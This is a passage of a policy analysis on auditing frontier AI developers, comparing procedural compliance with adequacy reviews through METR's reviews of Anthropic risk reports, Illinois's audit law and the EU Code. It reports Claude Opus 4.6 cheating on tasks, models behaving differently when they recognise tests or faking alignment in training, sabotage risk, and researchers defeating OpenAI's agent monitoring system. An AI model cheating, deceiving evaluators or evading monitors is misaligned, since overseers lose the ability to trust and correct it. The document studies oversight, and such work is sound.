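These scores need some caution because they measure whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a company may do more in practice than it puts in writing. Low scores may also be natural in a young field, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. But other reviewers have found similar gaps. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), frameworks often don't state why a developer chose a threshold or how test results translate into the severity and likelihood of harm. MIRI's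 *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* is much harsher, arguing that the gaps reflect real inadequacies in the developers' plans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes more cautiously that frameworks may not ensure effective risk management on their own, because so much depends on how well developers carry them out, which is a reason to check compliance too.

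*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a safety case can include evidence that the developer followed its framework, but to be complete, it must also show why following the framework avoids unacceptable risk. An auditor who checks only compliance leaves that second part untested.

There is no standard manual for judging adequacy. In May 2025, Homewood and colleagues cited a forthcoming paper on adequacy reviews by their co-author John Lidiard and others, but no published version seems to have appeared by October 2026. The method therefore has to come from proposals such as Schwab's, the industry's own account of outside assessments, and the few substantive reviews that have taken place.

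### Rebuilding the developer's argument

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes kinds of outside assessment that its members use or have considered. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders check whether the developer's own work is accurate, complete and soundly reasoned. In a robustness assessment, they use their own methods to test the developer's safety claims. The Forum also describes specialists who help a developer design or run its tests, whose work adds to the developer's assessment but does not check it.

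A full review of adequacy uses both approaches. In the earlier example, a developer's tests put its model below the threshold for biological weapons. The reviewer first reconstructs the developer's argument as a chain of claims. The argument might be that amateurs usually fail at the laboratory work, the model scores poorly on laboratory problems, and the testers got the best performance they could from it, so the model gives amateurs little help. The reviewer can then see which claims the conclusion depends on and which could fail without changing it.

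Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 sabotaging people's work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR set out this argument as three general claims and nine routes to harm, and criticised Anthropic for leaving unclear which evidence mattered most. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its own judgement would depend on, including that the company knew of no special tools or techniques that made the model more capable than METR had seen.

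The reviewer next checks the threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources. In the biology example, the reviewer asks experts where amateurs get stuck and checks that the test questions cover that stage.

A threat model can also be too narrow. Anthropic reasoned that the risk from automated research was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. In its 2026 review, METR objected that AI systems might do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people only chose the direction. Progress could then speed up enormously without the full automation that Anthropic was looking for. METR also pointed out that Anthropic used AI research as its early warning for every other science without arguing that AI research would come first. METR thought that assumption was probably correct, but wanted Anthropic to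 argue for it.

### One attempt or ten

The reviewer next tests the elicitation by comparing what the testers tried with what the people in the threat model would have the time and skill to try. The following figures are illustrative.

Suppose a framework requires one attempt at each task in a set and sets the warning level at solving half the tasks. The model has a 30% chance of success per attempt on every task. Staff run the test as instructed, save every prompt and answer, and report a score of about 30%. The developer finds that the model is below the warning level, and an auditor who checks only procedure finds nothing wrong.

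Someone who wants to misuse the model does not have to stop after one attempt. By the same arithmetic as for Anthropic's 2023 autonomy tests, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

If the framework is meant to guard against people who can try ten times, its fully documented test has supported the wrong determination.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so that failing once makes the next failure no more likely. But a model may fail a task repeatedly because it lacks some piece of knowledge. At the extreme, it might always solve 30% of the tasks and never solve the others, so its score would still be 30% after ten attempts. If it had a 60% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, its score would rise from 30% to about 50% after ten attempts. Both of these models, and the one the calculation assumes, would score 30% in a single-attempt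 test. The reviewer can tell them apart by running repeated attempts on a sample of tasks.

The calculation also assumes that the user can recognise a correct answer. A programmer can run ten versions of a program and keep the one that works. Someone with ten laboratory procedures may have to try them one at a time, which takes materials and months of work. A user who cannot tell good answers from bad ones and picks one at random has only a 30% chance of picking a correct one.

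A reviewer needs a threat model to tell whether an omission from a developer's tests matters. METR's 2025 review noted that Anthropic's published tests of Opus 4 had not included very expensive methods, such as running 1,000 independent attempts and choosing the most common answer. If the right answer comes up in 30% of attempts and no single wrong answer in more than 20%, this vote will almost always choose the right one. But if one wrong answer comes up in 40%, the vote will almost always choose that one. METR thought that such methods might let the model complete hour-long software tasks reliably. It still graded the gap as minor, because the methods were costly and impractical, and sabotage would probably require far more than the ability to complete hour-long tasks.

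### Repeating the tests and attacking the safeguards

The assessor then repeats the key evaluations or replaces them. Repeating every test is expensive, so assessors usually choose results that are surprising, important to safety or close to a threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, repeating tests often exposes mistakes in how the developer ran them, or scores that change when a question is reworded slightly. The assessor needs nearly the same version of the model, along with the original prompts and scoring rules. Even then, results will vary because the model's answers are partly random.

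The developer may also know about faults that its published report leaves out. During the review of Opus 4.6, Anthropic told METR privately that one set of experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability in question, but METR also thought it a little more likely that other experiments contained undetected errors, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

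Repeating a test accurately will not help if it measures the wrong thing, but an outside team can run its own test instead. METR was measuring Claude models on a separate set of software tasks and found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different equipment and different ways of detecting cheating for the two models. Still, it gave METR a reason to doubt Anthropic's account of Opus 4.6's character that METR could not have found in Anthropic's paperwork. METR took this approach further in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), making its own assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

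When two teams reach the same answer by different methods, that answer becomes more credible. But outside teams' methods vary in quality, and few people have both skill in drawing out a model's abilities and deep knowledge of a field such as biology.

The reviewer also has testers try to get past the model's refusals and filters as a determined user would, ideally on a version with the same protections as the one customers will use. The developer should tell the testers about known weaknesses so that they do not spend time rediscovering them. A successful attack is strong evidence that the safeguards are inadequate, but a failed one is weaker evidence that they are adequate, because other attackers may have more skill and time.

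Safeguards can also fail without anyone attacking them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog rud.is, describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automated systems that screen for dangerous material. The company did not notice the gap at the time. An approval for those safeguards could have been complete and correctly signed during all eleven months. Outside testers might have found the gap sooner, depending on where it was. So might a thorough procedural auditor who compared the system's logs with what the company said was running.

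Finally, the reviewer asks whether the conclusion follows from all the available evidence. The Forum lists several common mistakes developers make, including treating a lack of evidence for danger as evidence of safety, using the results that suit them and dismissing the others, and assuming that attackers will not try simple tricks. The reviewer then records each disagreement and how much it matters. METR uses three grades. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion. A significant issue adds real uncertainty to a claim but does not overturn the main conclusion. A critical issue is serious enough that METR would disagree with the main conclusion.

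### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the most detailed public examples of this kind of work. METR combined confirmatory assessment with results from its own tests. It has not yet recorded a critical issue in a published review.

| Review | What METR could see | What it accepted | What it disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The unredacted report, an internal review, sample test data, written answers and one formal staff interview | The risk is low | How much the alignment tests could reveal, and how Anthropic judged the difficulty of some routes to harm |
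| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | The risk is very low but not negligible | The strength of the alignment tests, and the evidence for limits on the model's abilities |
| May 2026: research automated by Claude Opus 4.6 | The survey questions, details of the follow-up, some monitoring results and an internal review | The risk is very low, on the strength of outside evidence | Whether Anthropic's own evidence was enough to establish this |

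The alignment tests in the table check the model for harmful goals or dishonest behaviour. METR doubted their sensitivity, partly because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

Researchers read a model's written reasoning for signs of harmful intentions, but that reasoning becomes less informative if training has rewarded the model for making it look acceptable. Anthropic first indicated on METR's checklist that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the reasoning. When METR asked for details in 2025, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An auditor who checked only that the checklist was complete could have stopped before the correction.

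METR still had to take a good deal on trust. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute. To check for misrepresentation, it asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it managed only one interview before it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which Brundage and colleagues do not think is feasible yet.

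Both of METR's conclusions about Opus 4.6 depended partly on what happened after the model's release. In March, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident. In May, in a summary of its original review of the automated-research section, METR (2026) said that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based only on the evidence in the company's report. It agreed because its own tests, and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field, pointed to a low risk. An auditor working before release would have had no record of public use, and so would have had to run more tests, ask Anthropic for more evidence, or report that the case was unproven.

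Anthropic also had some control over what the public could read. In 2025 it checked METR's text before publication and changed nothing. For both 2026 reviews, it had a general right to veto publication. METR rephrased one minor point in the March review to protect confidential information, and the May review had no redactions. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that each 2026 review was under way, so people would have noticed a veto. METR wants to limit the company's control to redactions in future.

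Outside reviews also do not always happen. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

### When the auditor disagrees with the developer

The objection that an auditor of adequacy can offer only a rival opinion is serious for some findings. METR and Anthropic looked at many of the same alignment tests and drew different conclusions about how much the tests could reveal, a disagreement that no one could settle by looking up a fact such as a date.

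Other findings in the same reviews are much less a matter of opinion. Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 employees in its survey believed Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold. Five of them had at first given more worrying answers, and Anthropic had followed up with each one. METR learned that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Anyone with the responses could check this, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it. A reader can just as easily check whether Anthropic had argued for using AI research as an early warning.

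METR's May review also shows that an auditor can fault a developer's case without disputing its conclusion. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not support that conclusion. Comparing only their opinions of the risk would not have revealed this problem. It matters for later decisions because a company that reaches the right answer by a weak method may use the same method on a more dangerous model.

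Auditors can also make their judgements easier to challenge. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed seven criteria for grading frameworks from A to F. They urged outsiders to start practising, because regulators may have to make such judgements and the skills take time to develop. Stelling and colleagues used their 65 criteria to make 780 judgements, and for each one they published a quotation, a score, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. They concede that the scoring is subjective, but a company that disagrees can point to the judgement it thinks is wrong, which it could not do with an overall verdict of "inadequate".

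Developers should have a chance to reply before the audit is final. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones. After Anthropic revised its report and answered questions, the published version listed nine minor issues and three significant ones, some of them new. In March 2026, further revisions led METR to drop another six minor issues and two significant ones. Outsiders can't fully judge whether these changes were right, because some of Anthropic's answers remain private, but METR published both versions of its 2026 reviews with lists of what it had removed.

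The developer's determination is also an opinion, and it comes from a company that may profit from releasing the model. Under the arrangement with METR, the auditor gives its own assessment, but Anthropic still makes the decision. Anthropic's directors can read both assessments and ask the company's officials to answer a criticism the directors might otherwise never have heard.

The objection is strongest when the auditor judges the framework itself. An auditor can show that a developer has given no reason for setting a threshold where it did, or that the required safeguards would not stop the attackers they are meant to stop. But expertise in testing models gives an auditor no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Schwab would leave that decision to regulators, who would set minimum criteria for auditors to apply.

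## Policies and laws that combine the two

Outsiders can examine both procedure and adequacy and give a separate verdict on each. On this third view, either different reviewers should answer the two questions, or one reviewer should answer both and apply a different standard to each. A reader given only a single overall grade cannot tell whether it reflects a missing signature or a disputed judgement about a biology test.

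Dividing the work can also improve each part. When METR reviewed Anthropic's reasoning, it had to accept the company's estimates of effective compute without verifying them. A procedural auditor who already had access to the training logs could check those figures and pass them on, so that METR could concentrate on their implications. The same auditor might notice that staff gave the model only one attempt at every task and, without knowing whether that matters, report it to someone who does. This only works if the two reviewers are required to talk to each other, since otherwise each may assume that the other has dealt with the problem.

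### Three ways to divide the work

One design has an auditor check procedure every year while experts review a few of the developer's capability determinations in depth. This makes good use of the small number of people who can judge such decisions, but someone has to choose which decisions they see. Suppose a developer makes twelve determinations in a year, two of them unsound, and the experts have time for three. If they choose three at random, the probability that they see at least one of the unsound ones is

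1 − (10 × 9 × 8) / (12 × 11 × 10) ≈ 0.45

The experts should do better if they concentrate on close calls, where mistakes are more likely to change the outcome. But they would normally identify close calls from the developer's scores. In the earlier example, a model scored 30% on single attempts against a warning level of 50%, although with ten attempts it would have solved about 97% of the tasks. A rule that sent the experts every score within ten points of the warning level would have missed this model. It would be safer for the experts to also review a few determinations chosen at random and any that the procedural auditor finds odd.

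Under a reasonableness test, one auditor judges both procedural compliance and substantive adequacy, but the standard for adequacy is more forgiving. The auditor asks whether a competent developer could have reached the company's conclusion, even if the auditor would not have. The auditor also has to consider what evidence a competent developer would have gathered, because otherwise a company could make almost any conclusion look reasonable by testing badly.

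We can apply this test to the three hypothetical models that each scored 30% on single attempts. A competent developer would have given each model more attempts. If ten attempts raise the score to 97%, no competent developer could place the model below the warning level, so the auditor reports that the determination was unreasonable. If the score rises to about 50%, competent developers might disagree, so the auditor lets the determination stand. If the score stays at 30%, the conclusion was reasonable even though the testing was poor.

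The auditor therefore has to say whether the test applies to the conclusion or to the reasoning behind it. In the case on automated research that METR reviewed in May 2026, Anthropic's conclusion would have passed, but its reasoning might well have failed.

A reasonableness test partly answers the complaint that an auditor of adequacy only offers a rival opinion. An auditor who calls a determination unreasonable claims that it falls outside the range of defensible answers, which is harder to show than a disagreement and harder to dismiss. The test's weakness is that "competent" usually means competent by industry standards. All twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored did badly on defining a risk tolerance, so an auditor who compares each developer with its peers will consider it normal to leave one out.

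In the last design, an auditor checks the steps and reports to a public regulator, which decides whether the tests and safeguards were good enough. Officials who answer to the public therefore decide how much risk the public should bear. Anthropic favours something similar for the whole industry. In version 3.4 of its policy, it writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers, deciding which of them must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate. It treats national regulation as one form this could take.

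A regulator needs experts and evidence to judge each model itself, but it could supervise the auditors instead. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's guide to a new Illinois statute, two members of Congress have released a discussion draft under which the federal government would license independent verification organisations. Large developers would hire these organisations to audit them. Virginia has told its officials to study whether such a scheme is feasible. Licensing would let a regulator influence the quality of audits without judging each model, but someone would still have to write the criteria the auditors apply.

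### Anthropic's two reviews

Anthropic's policy broadly follows the first design. Since version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, it has provided for two kinds of outside review. One is a roughly annual review, carried over from version 2.2 and still limited to procedural compliance. The other covers the company's Risk Reports.

Under Section 3.6.3 of version 3.4, reviewers of a Risk Report assess whether it contains enough information and consider "the strength of the Risk Report's reasoning and analysis". They also state which key claims they dispute, recommend ways to reduce the risks, and evaluate what Anthropic has removed from the public version, including whether any of the missing material is relevant to their disagreements. The reviewers are therefore judging substantive adequacy, mainly whether the evidence supports the conclusion. They do not have to check whether Anthropic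 followed its own policy. They are given no fixed measure of acceptable risk, so they have to use their own.

Under the policy, these reviewers see the report with only the redactions the law requires. They can publish anything except confidential information, including concerns about how Anthropic behaved during the review. METR had less freedom in its reviews earlier in 2026, when Anthropic could veto publication. Reviewers must understand how tests can mislead, for example when a model pretends during training to share its developer's aims. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and Anthropic avoids teams whose success depends entirely on continuing to work with it and similar companies.

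Anthropic has to commission a full review only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted".

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. Either the model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress must have doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. A model that could help an amateur produce a biological weapon would not qualify on that basis alone. Anthropic itself decides whether the threshold has been crossed, so a mistaken decision could remove its duty to let outsiders look for mistakes.

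A report counts as significantly redacted if it omits so much that an outside reader could not meaningfully decide whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can make that finding. This condition makes some sense, because anyone can review a public version that is nearly complete. But a reader of even a full report cannot question staff or ask for the underlying data, and METR found several of the problems in Anthropic's earlier reports by doing so. Anthropic also expects employees who have seen the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much. Version 3.4 weakened this check slightly by guaranteeing the fully unredacted report to at least 200 employees, whereas the previous version promised it to all staff with regular clearance.

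Version 3.2, in April 2026, added a way to get an outside review that doesn't depend on either condition. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report. The Trust also approves the reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. Version 3.4 specifies that the review can cover the whole report or particular sections, and can be public or private. The Trust could therefore have experts examine a doubtful determination about biological weapons, which the automatic trigger doesn't cover. Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not used this power for the August 2026 report.

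GovAI criticised the policy before the Trust had this power. Its researchers objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with independent review only under narrow conditions. Anthropic had explained that no established organisations exist to do broader reviews, but the researchers were not persuaded. They argued that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them, which would show demand. The Trust's new power answers part of this criticism, but outsiders get less assurance from a body that may request a review than from a rule that requires one.

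Anthropic has gone further than its policy requires. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's first such report, as practice for possible future duties under the policy, and released it with METR's review. METR later published reviews of two sections of the August 2026 Risk Report, the one on misalignment on October 20 and the one on automated research on November 5. Neither review covers the report's assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. A full review under the policy would need at least one outside reviewer for every section.

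These reviews also come late. Anthropic shares a Risk Report with reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and asks them to comment publicly 30 days after they receive it. It publishes a report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If a model is released just after that date, the current report could appear a month later without covering it, the next report six months after that, and the outside comments more than a month later still, about eight months after the release. Anthropic publishes an interim analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the provision for outside review covers only Risk Reports. The company says it will try to work towards finishing external reviews before the board sees the report.

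Even an early review would not bind the company, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision. The board and the Trust must also approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's case for proceeding relies heavily on arguing that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. Reviewers can influence the decision by persuading these people, or employees and the public.

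### What the Illinois auditor will check

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. The audit requirement applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a safety framework and must hire an auditor every year.

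The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied". The auditor must describe and explain any material deviations, include the developer's rationale for them, and recommend improvements to the developer's policies and processes for ensuring compliance. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has designated and empowered senior staff to carry out the work. The report lists the people who took part in the audit and their conflicts of interest, and describes the audit's methods.

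The word "material" gives the auditor some discretion. Finishing a test three days late, as Anthropic did in 2024, might not count as material, whereas missing a whole round of testing almost certainly would. Requiring the rationale is also sensible, because readers could then see when a developer broke a rule for a good reason, such as replacing a prescribed test with a harder one.

Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices and show that they are competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify with the help of contracted specialists. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski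 (2026) complain that the statute describes a profession that does not exist.

Law firms disagree about how much of the law the audit covers. DLA Piper takes it to cover only the section on frameworks, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as an audit of the framework requirements. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act, as do Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which was published before the governor signed the bill.

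The text supports the narrower reading. Section 10(d) calls for an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section" and repeats the phrase when listing the findings the auditor must report. The drafters wrote "this Act" when they meant the whole law, as they did a few lines later when they gave the auditor access to everything the developer publishes under it. The audit therefore covers Section 10, which includes more than its heading, "Frontier AI framework", suggests.

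| Duty | Where it appears | Within the audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a framework, and review it every year | Section 10(a) and (b) | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Section 10(c) | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Section 10(e) | Yes |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Section 10(f) | Yes |
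| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Section 15 | No |
| File disclosure statements and pay fees | Section 18 | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | Section 20 | No |

The best argument for the broader reading comes from Section 17, which lets developers comply with certain federal rules instead of the Illinois ones. To qualify, the federal rules must require audits of a developer's risk assessments and incident reporting that are at least equivalent to the audits Illinois requires. This suggests the drafters may have thought their own audit covered incident reporting. But Section 17 only sets a test for federal rules, while Section 10(d) sets what the Illinois auditor examines. The auditor will still learn something about how a company handles incidents, because the company's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to them. However, an incident report that reached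 the state late, after 80 hours, would not be a finding under Section 10 unless the company had promised in its framework to meet the deadline.

### How close Illinois comes to adequacy

*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the Illinois audit as relatively modest because it verifies compliance with the developer's own framework and does not evaluate the model's capabilities or the adequacy of its safeguards. This fairly describes the audit's main purpose, though a few provisions bring the auditor closer to judging adequacy.

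One is in the list of subjects that a framework must address. The developer must describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. But the developer conducts this review itself, and the auditor checks whether it happened as the framework described. The Act does not set a minimum level of protection that the safeguards must reach.

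A developer must also describe its approach to incorporating national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. This requirement could matter more over time. Suppose a standards body publishes a method for testing whether a model can help make biological weapons, and a developer promises in its framework to use it. If the method requires ten attempts per task, an Illinois auditor can report a developer that made only one. The audit would still judge compliance, but with criteria that the developer did not write alone.

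Assessing internal controls requires more judgement. An auditor can confirm from an organisation chart that a company has a chief safety officer, but to decide whether that officer is "empowered", the auditor might have to ask if the officer has ever delayed a launch or can refuse to approve one. DLA Piper notes that the Act does not define internal controls. Latham & Watkins suggest that they could include board oversight of catastrophic risk and a documented route for escalating incidents. The auditor would be judging whether these arrangements are good enough to make the company keep its promises, but not whether the promises would keep anyone safe.

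The ban on misleading statements comes closest. Under Section 10(f), a developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Since the audit covers compliance with all of Section 10, it should cover this duty. Suppose a developer announces that its model is well below the threshold for biological weapons, but bases the claim on a test that gave the model only one attempt per task. To decide whether the announcement was misleading, the auditor has to judge whether the test was good enough to support it.

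The ban does not apply to a developer's statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere belief does not excuse an unreasonable claim. An auditor applying this provision would therefore use a form of the reasonableness test described above to judge what the company has told people about its safeguards, and only indirectly the safeguards themselves. A company could reduce its legal exposure by saying less, but it would still have to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results with each new model.

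Auditors may not read their task this way. They might decide that misleading statements are a matter for the attorney general and check only that somebody at the company approves public claims before publication. The first reports, in 2028 at the earliest, should give some indication.

The choice of document also affects what the auditor can examine. GovAI notes that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. If Anthropic uses that document in Illinois, the auditor will compare the company's conduct with it rather than with the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Illinois audit would then not cover Anthropic's provision for outside review of Risk Reports unless the compliance framework contained a similar promise.

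Illinois does not leave adequacy to its regulators either. The developer sends a redacted copy of the audit report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and can remove material that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the unredacted version. The law exempts unredacted reports from public records requests, so its drafters evidently thought officials might sometimes hold one. But an agency that normally sees a redacted account of whether a company followed its framework is not well placed to judge whether the framework was good enough.

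According to NYU Stern, trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the law, arguing that an audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, methods or settled safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. NYU Stern replies that the delay until 2028 gives time to prepare and that a compliance audit is a modest demand. It also wants other states to go further by setting substantive standards for what counts as an adequate framework.

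### New York, California and the European Union

According to NYU Stern, New York initially passed an audit requirement similar to Illinois's in its RAISE Act, before Illinois did, but dropped it after months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence. The final Act and California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, both require large developers to publish and follow a framework, but neither requires an independent audit.

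Both laws require a framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. Such assessments would concern adequacy, but as Latham & Watkins point out, the developer describes this commitment for itself. A company could promise a thorough outside assessment of every new model, or say only that it consults outsiders when it thinks this would be useful.

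Illinois has the same requirement, and its annual audit could give it more force. If a developer's framework promises that outside experts will review every determination about biological weapons before release, the auditor can check that they did so and that they received the promised access. Illinois law therefore allows a combined arrangement like Anthropic's, in which the experts judge adequacy, with an enforceable check on whether their reviews take place. However, it leaves each developer to decide whether to promise those reviews.

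The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, separates the two questions more clearly than any of the American laws. Companies can sign the Code to show how they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months once a model is on the market, or sooner if they have reason to think something has seriously undermined a framework or their adherence to it.

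This assessment has two parts, adequacy and adherence. To assess adequacy, a company considers whether the framework's processes and measures are appropriate for the risks from its models, given how people use the models now and how that use is likely to change over the next year. To assess adherence, it lists any departures from the framework, gives the reasons for them and explains how it will correct them. The two parts correspond to framework adequacy and procedural compliance, two of the four questions an auditor can ask.

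The company carries out both parts itself. Elsewhere, the Code gives outside evaluators a role in testing individual models, but a company can go without them in some circumstances, including when it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code also calls for evaluators to have appropriate access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

The EU's regulator has more power to check the company's answers. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office unredacted access to their frameworks. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so when the company's information is insufficient or when it needs to investigate a serious risk. This resembles the design in which a regulator judges adequacy, except that no independent auditor first checks whether the company followed its framework. The Commission has to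 rely on the company's own account of whether it did, or investigate for itself.

### Auditors by agreement

Developers have also accepted outside scrutiny that no law requires. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor can test internal controls without judging whether a model is safe, so how well the accord checks adequacy depends on the criteria the auditors apply. A company that ignored an unfavourable finding would not be breaking the law.

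Anthropic and OpenAI made a separate pledge that month to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company first, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match it. The METR researchers who joined Anthropic in October are an early result. Embedded evaluators can see a decision while staff are still making it, whereas an annual auditor would have to reconstruct it from records. They may notice that a company skipped a step, and they also have the skills and access to judge whether the step would have helped.

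A shorter exercise at OpenAI shows what technical access can add. On October 22, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents for misaligned behaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March, with comparable results. An auditor who checked only procedure could have confirmed that either company's monitoring system was running every day without finding these weaknesses.

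Evaluators who work closely with a company's staff may find it harder to stay independent, especially if they later have to criticise tests they advised on. An auditor from another organisation could reduce this problem by checking each year whether the evaluators received the access they were promised and whether the company answered their objections.

The main arrangements assign the two judgements as follows.

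| Arrangement | Who judges procedure, and against what | Who judges adequacy, and against what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | A third party, about once a year, against the policy's main procedural commitments | Outside experts, for some Risk Reports, using their own view of the evidence and reasoning |
| Illinois, from 2028 | An independent auditor, every year, against Section 10 and the developer's framework | Mainly the developer; the auditor assesses internal controls and may have to judge whether statements about risk were reasonable |
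| New York and California | No independent auditor required | The developer, with whatever third-party assessments its framework promises |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, at least once a year, against its own framework | The developer, against the risks from its models; the Commission can make its own evaluation |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, where they notice that the company has missed a step | The evaluators, using their own methods and judgement |

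## Whether auditors can judge adequacy reliably

Several of these arrangements give an outsider a say on adequacy, which makes sense only if the outsider's conclusions are reliable. A reliable opinion is usually right, and a second qualified reviewer would usually reach the same verdict from the same evidence. Agreement is easier to measure than accuracy, because nobody can look up whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Reviewers who share a mistaken assumption can agree and be wrong. But if two competent reviewers often give opposite verdicts on the same file, at least one of them is often wrong, and a reader cannot tell which.

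### Who has the skills

Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm that could review a developer's compliance, rating each as high, medium or low on five criteria. The largest accounting firms rate high on experience with compliance reviews and low on AI expertise. Firms that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, rate the opposite way. No kind of firm rates high on both. Specialist AI audit firms rate medium on both, but they mostly examine products built on AI models and have less experience with the most capable models.

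The authors assigned these ratings themselves. They explain each one briefly and cite research for some, but they did not test how well any reviewer judges a case. METR is among the authors' affiliations. An audit of adequacy would need a different mix of skills from the compliance reviews the authors had in mind. When the question is whether a biology test was hard enough, experience with compliance work matters less and knowing how to test a model matters much more.

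Homewood and colleagues suggest that firms work together, for example an accounting firm with an evaluation firm or with individual experts. The accountants could confirm from the logs that staff tested the version they later released, and the evaluators could judge whether one attempt per task was enough. This would prevent some mistakes, but it would not make the evaluators' judgement more reliable, because the accountants don't know enough to check it.

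A joint opinion can also hide disagreement within the team. Homewood and colleagues warn that sharing a review between organisations can blur accountability for its outcome. A mixed team could reduce both problems by stating who made each finding and publishing any dissent. Illinois will let auditors meet its expertise requirement by contracting with specialists, so readers of those audits may face the same problems.

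### Whether experts have firm ground

Even skilled specialists may lack a clear standard to apply, as Anthropic's complaint about subjective assessments suggests. The company had noted in its reports on two successive models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research.

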